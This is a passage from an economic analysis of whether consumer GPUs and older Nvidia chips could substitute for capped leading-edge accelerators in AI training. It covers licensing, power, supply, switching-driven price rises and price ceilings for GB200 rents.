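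Lambda's *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*, a post by a company that sells and rents GPU servers, notes that the license doesn't define a data center. Lambda thinks a small rack of machines in an office server room, used as remote workstations, shouldn't count. A university laboratory with 24 cards might be comfortable with that interpretation, but a company planning to install a million cards could not plausibly claim that its site isn't a data center.

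Rental marketplaces openly offer RTX 4090s, so Nvidia's terms don't stop everyone. But a large cloud company buys most of its chips from Nvidia and has much more to lose from a dispute than a small marketplace does. A cap would give Nvidia reason to waive the restriction, so that it could sell more consumer cards, but also reason to enforce it more strictly, to protect the high prices of its data-center chips.

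The license also forbids users to bypass technical limits in the software, which could rule out changes like those Luo, Cui and colleagues made for Puro-2B. One change let the network adapter access the cards' memory directly, which raised the speed of gradient exchange across three servers from 8.87 to 19.93 gigabytes per second. A company unwilling to make such changes would get a lower MFU on a large cluster than they did, so the cards would become worth buying only at a higher premium.

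Engineering labor is a fixed cost, so it matters most for small buyers. A team of forty developers at $150,000 each, the same illustration as for DeepSeek, costs $6 million a year. For a company that spends $20 million a year on substitute hardware, the team adds 30% to the cost of each effective FLOP, which would turn a premium of −20% slightly positive. For a company that spends $1 billion, the same team adds 0.6%. Consumer cards have their largest advantage on small models, but the buyers who train those models can least afford custom software. Published training systems such as MEPipe and RoundPipe save them most of that work.

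Site power limits frontier laboratories more. The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 64,000 GB200s for 100 days at 40% MFU and 90% goodput. They would need about 134 megawatts at the GB300's figure of 480 chips per megawatt. A million RTX 5090s would need nearly 900 megawatts. If a laboratory filled a 134-megawatt site with RTX 5090s, the run would take almost two years. A laboratory that expects its model to be out of date by then would reject the cards at any price.

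Large numbers of cards are also difficult to collect. A buyer could find the 96 cards used for Puro-2B, enough to fill twelve servers, through resellers. A million cards would cost $5 billion at September's lowest listed price, but an order of that size would exhaust the cheap listings almost immediately. By mid-October, Nvidia's own store already had no RTX 5090s and the card cost $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*.

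These barriers have a cost, even where no one has estimated it. A customer who stays with B200s at three times the cost per effective FLOP is paying for convenience, legal certainty or speed. If leading-edge rents rose further, more customers would presumably find the barriers worth overcoming, but we can't tell how many from the table of premiums.

### How switching changes prices and supply

The premiums above take the substitutes' prices as fixed. In practice, buyers who switch to a substitute will push its price up. If two chips are interchangeable for a job, the substitute's price should rise until both cost the same per effective FLOP:

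> rise in the substitute's cost = (1 + rise in the leading-edge chip's cost) ÷ (1 + break-even premium) − 1

Suppose a cap doubled the all-in cost of a GB200. The H100 becomes worth buying at a premium of 58%, so its cost would rise by 27%, at which point switching to it would save a buyer nothing. The gain would go to the companies that already owned H100s. The A100 becomes worth buying for frontier training only at a premium of about 225%, so a doubling would not make frontier laboratories bid for it, though demand from other users might still raise its price.

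Short-term B200 rents rose 28% from May to November 2026, clearly more than those of the H100 and A100, according to Silicon Data figures cited in 钛媒体's Chinese news report *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. If all customers had considered the B200 and H100 interchangeable for training, the H100 would have rented for $4.18 in late November instead of $2.95.

The same report shows that B200 rents rose by 22% on twelve-month contracts and 14% on two-year contracts. The smaller increase on the longer contracts makes sense if customers expect new chips to relieve the shortage. A lasting cap would remove that expectation, so long-contract prices would probably rise towards short-term ones. Frontier laboratories, which own much of their computing power or rent it on long contracts, would feel the shortage much more than they do now.

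Older chips can't relieve a shortage for long because almost no new ones reach the market. Epoch AI's sales estimates show no A100 sales after the end of 2023. Spending on H100s and H200s fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. A laboratory that buys used A100s therefore takes computing power from another user without adding to the total, unless higher prices bring idle chips back into use or persuade owners to keep chips they would otherwise have scrapped. Customers were already renting 90% of the A100s listed on rental services by September 2026, so few idle ones remain there.

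If frontier laboratories outbid other users for H100s under a cap, frontier training could keep growing for a time while the world's total computing power stayed the same. The other users would have to use slower chips or do less computing.

Consumer cards are different because Nvidia still makes them, so extra demand could increase total supply if manufacturing capacity allows. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) describes a rumor that Nvidia would stop making the RTX 5090 and reserve its processor for professional AI workstation cards. A week later, Tom's Hardware relayed Taiwanese reports in which a senior Nvidia executive said the card was still in production but in limited supply. Even if the rumor is false, the RTX 5090 competes for production capacity and memory with products that earn Nvidia more money.

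A cap on data-center accelerators alone could reverse that competition, because Nvidia would have spare manufacturing capacity and a reason to use it for consumer cards. Nvidia could also make those cards much better for training by enabling direct transfers between them and removing the limit on FP32 accumulation. Removing that limit would double the RTX 5090's BF16 speed, which would halve its cost per effective FLOP at the same MFU. For the frontier run, its premium would fall from 220–740% to 60–320%, not counting any improvement from faster transfers.

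If the cap instead limited the output of the most advanced chip production lines, consumer cards would count toward the same limit. Nvidia would probably make fewer of them, since a data-center chip earns much more from the same capacity. Consumer card prices would then rise along with those of leading-edge chips. The definition of the cap may therefore matter more than the current retail price for anyone planning to train on consumer cards.

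### A ceiling on the capped chip's price

No one should pay more for a leading-edge chip than it would cost to do the same job on a substitute. For an hour of a GB200's time:

> price ceiling = GB200's ordinary hourly cost × (1 + substitute's break-even premium)

The premium, and therefore the ceiling on the GB200's price, depends on the job. For the small model, an RTX 5090 at current retail prices becomes worth buying once a GB200 costs between $2.30 and $4.00 an hour, compared with its ordinary cost of $2.27. For the frontier run, the GB200's price would have to reach $7.30 to $19.00 an hour before the same card was worth buying. The equivalent range is $6.60 to $8.40 for an A100 and $3.30 to $3.80 for an H100.

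The lowest ceiling on the GB200's price applies only while H100s are available at their ordinary price. The 4 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold outside China by late 2025 are enough for about 25 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but most of them already have users. As frontier laboratories bought or rented these chips, the H100's price would rise, and so would the ceiling. Once the GB200 reached about $7 an hour, A100s would also become worth using for frontier training. The supply of used A100s is limited too, so they would hold down the GB200's price only for a while.

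A substitute sets a firmer ceiling on the price of leading-edge chips if manufacturers can produce it in large numbers, because its own price doesn't have to rise with demand. Consumer cards could set such a ceiling for small models if a cap didn't restrict their production. For frontier training, the GB200's price could triple or more before even plentiful consumer cards became worth buying.

The difference between the two ceilings also affects who gets the capped chips. If the GB200's cost rose to $5 an hour, a developer training a 2-billion-parameter model would do better with RTX 5090s, even at $9,500 each. A frontier laboratory would look for H100s first, and if their price had also risen, it would keep buying GB200s. Because developers of small models have good alternatives, they would give up the capped chips before frontier laboratories did, which would soften the cap's effect on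 the largest runs.

Current rents exceed several of these ceilings. When an H100 rents for $2.95 an hour, a B200 is worth at most $6.71 an hour for BF16 training at equal MFU, but it rented for $9.52 in late November. Demand from customers who run models instead of training them can explain much of that difference. According to SemiAnalysis, serving DeepSeek R1, a large mixture-of-experts model, at 54 tokens per second per user costs 8.2 cents per million tokens on GB200 racks and 59 cents on H100s. That is a break-even premium of 620% for the H100, more than ten times its premium for training. At 100 tokens per second, the costs are 11 cents and $2.18, and the premium is nearly 1,900%.

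Customers serving such models can outbid almost anyone who wants a GB200 only for training. If there were enough of them to take most of the capped supply, the GB200's price could rise well above every training ceiling. Laboratories would then move their training to H100s long before these customers gave up their GB200s.
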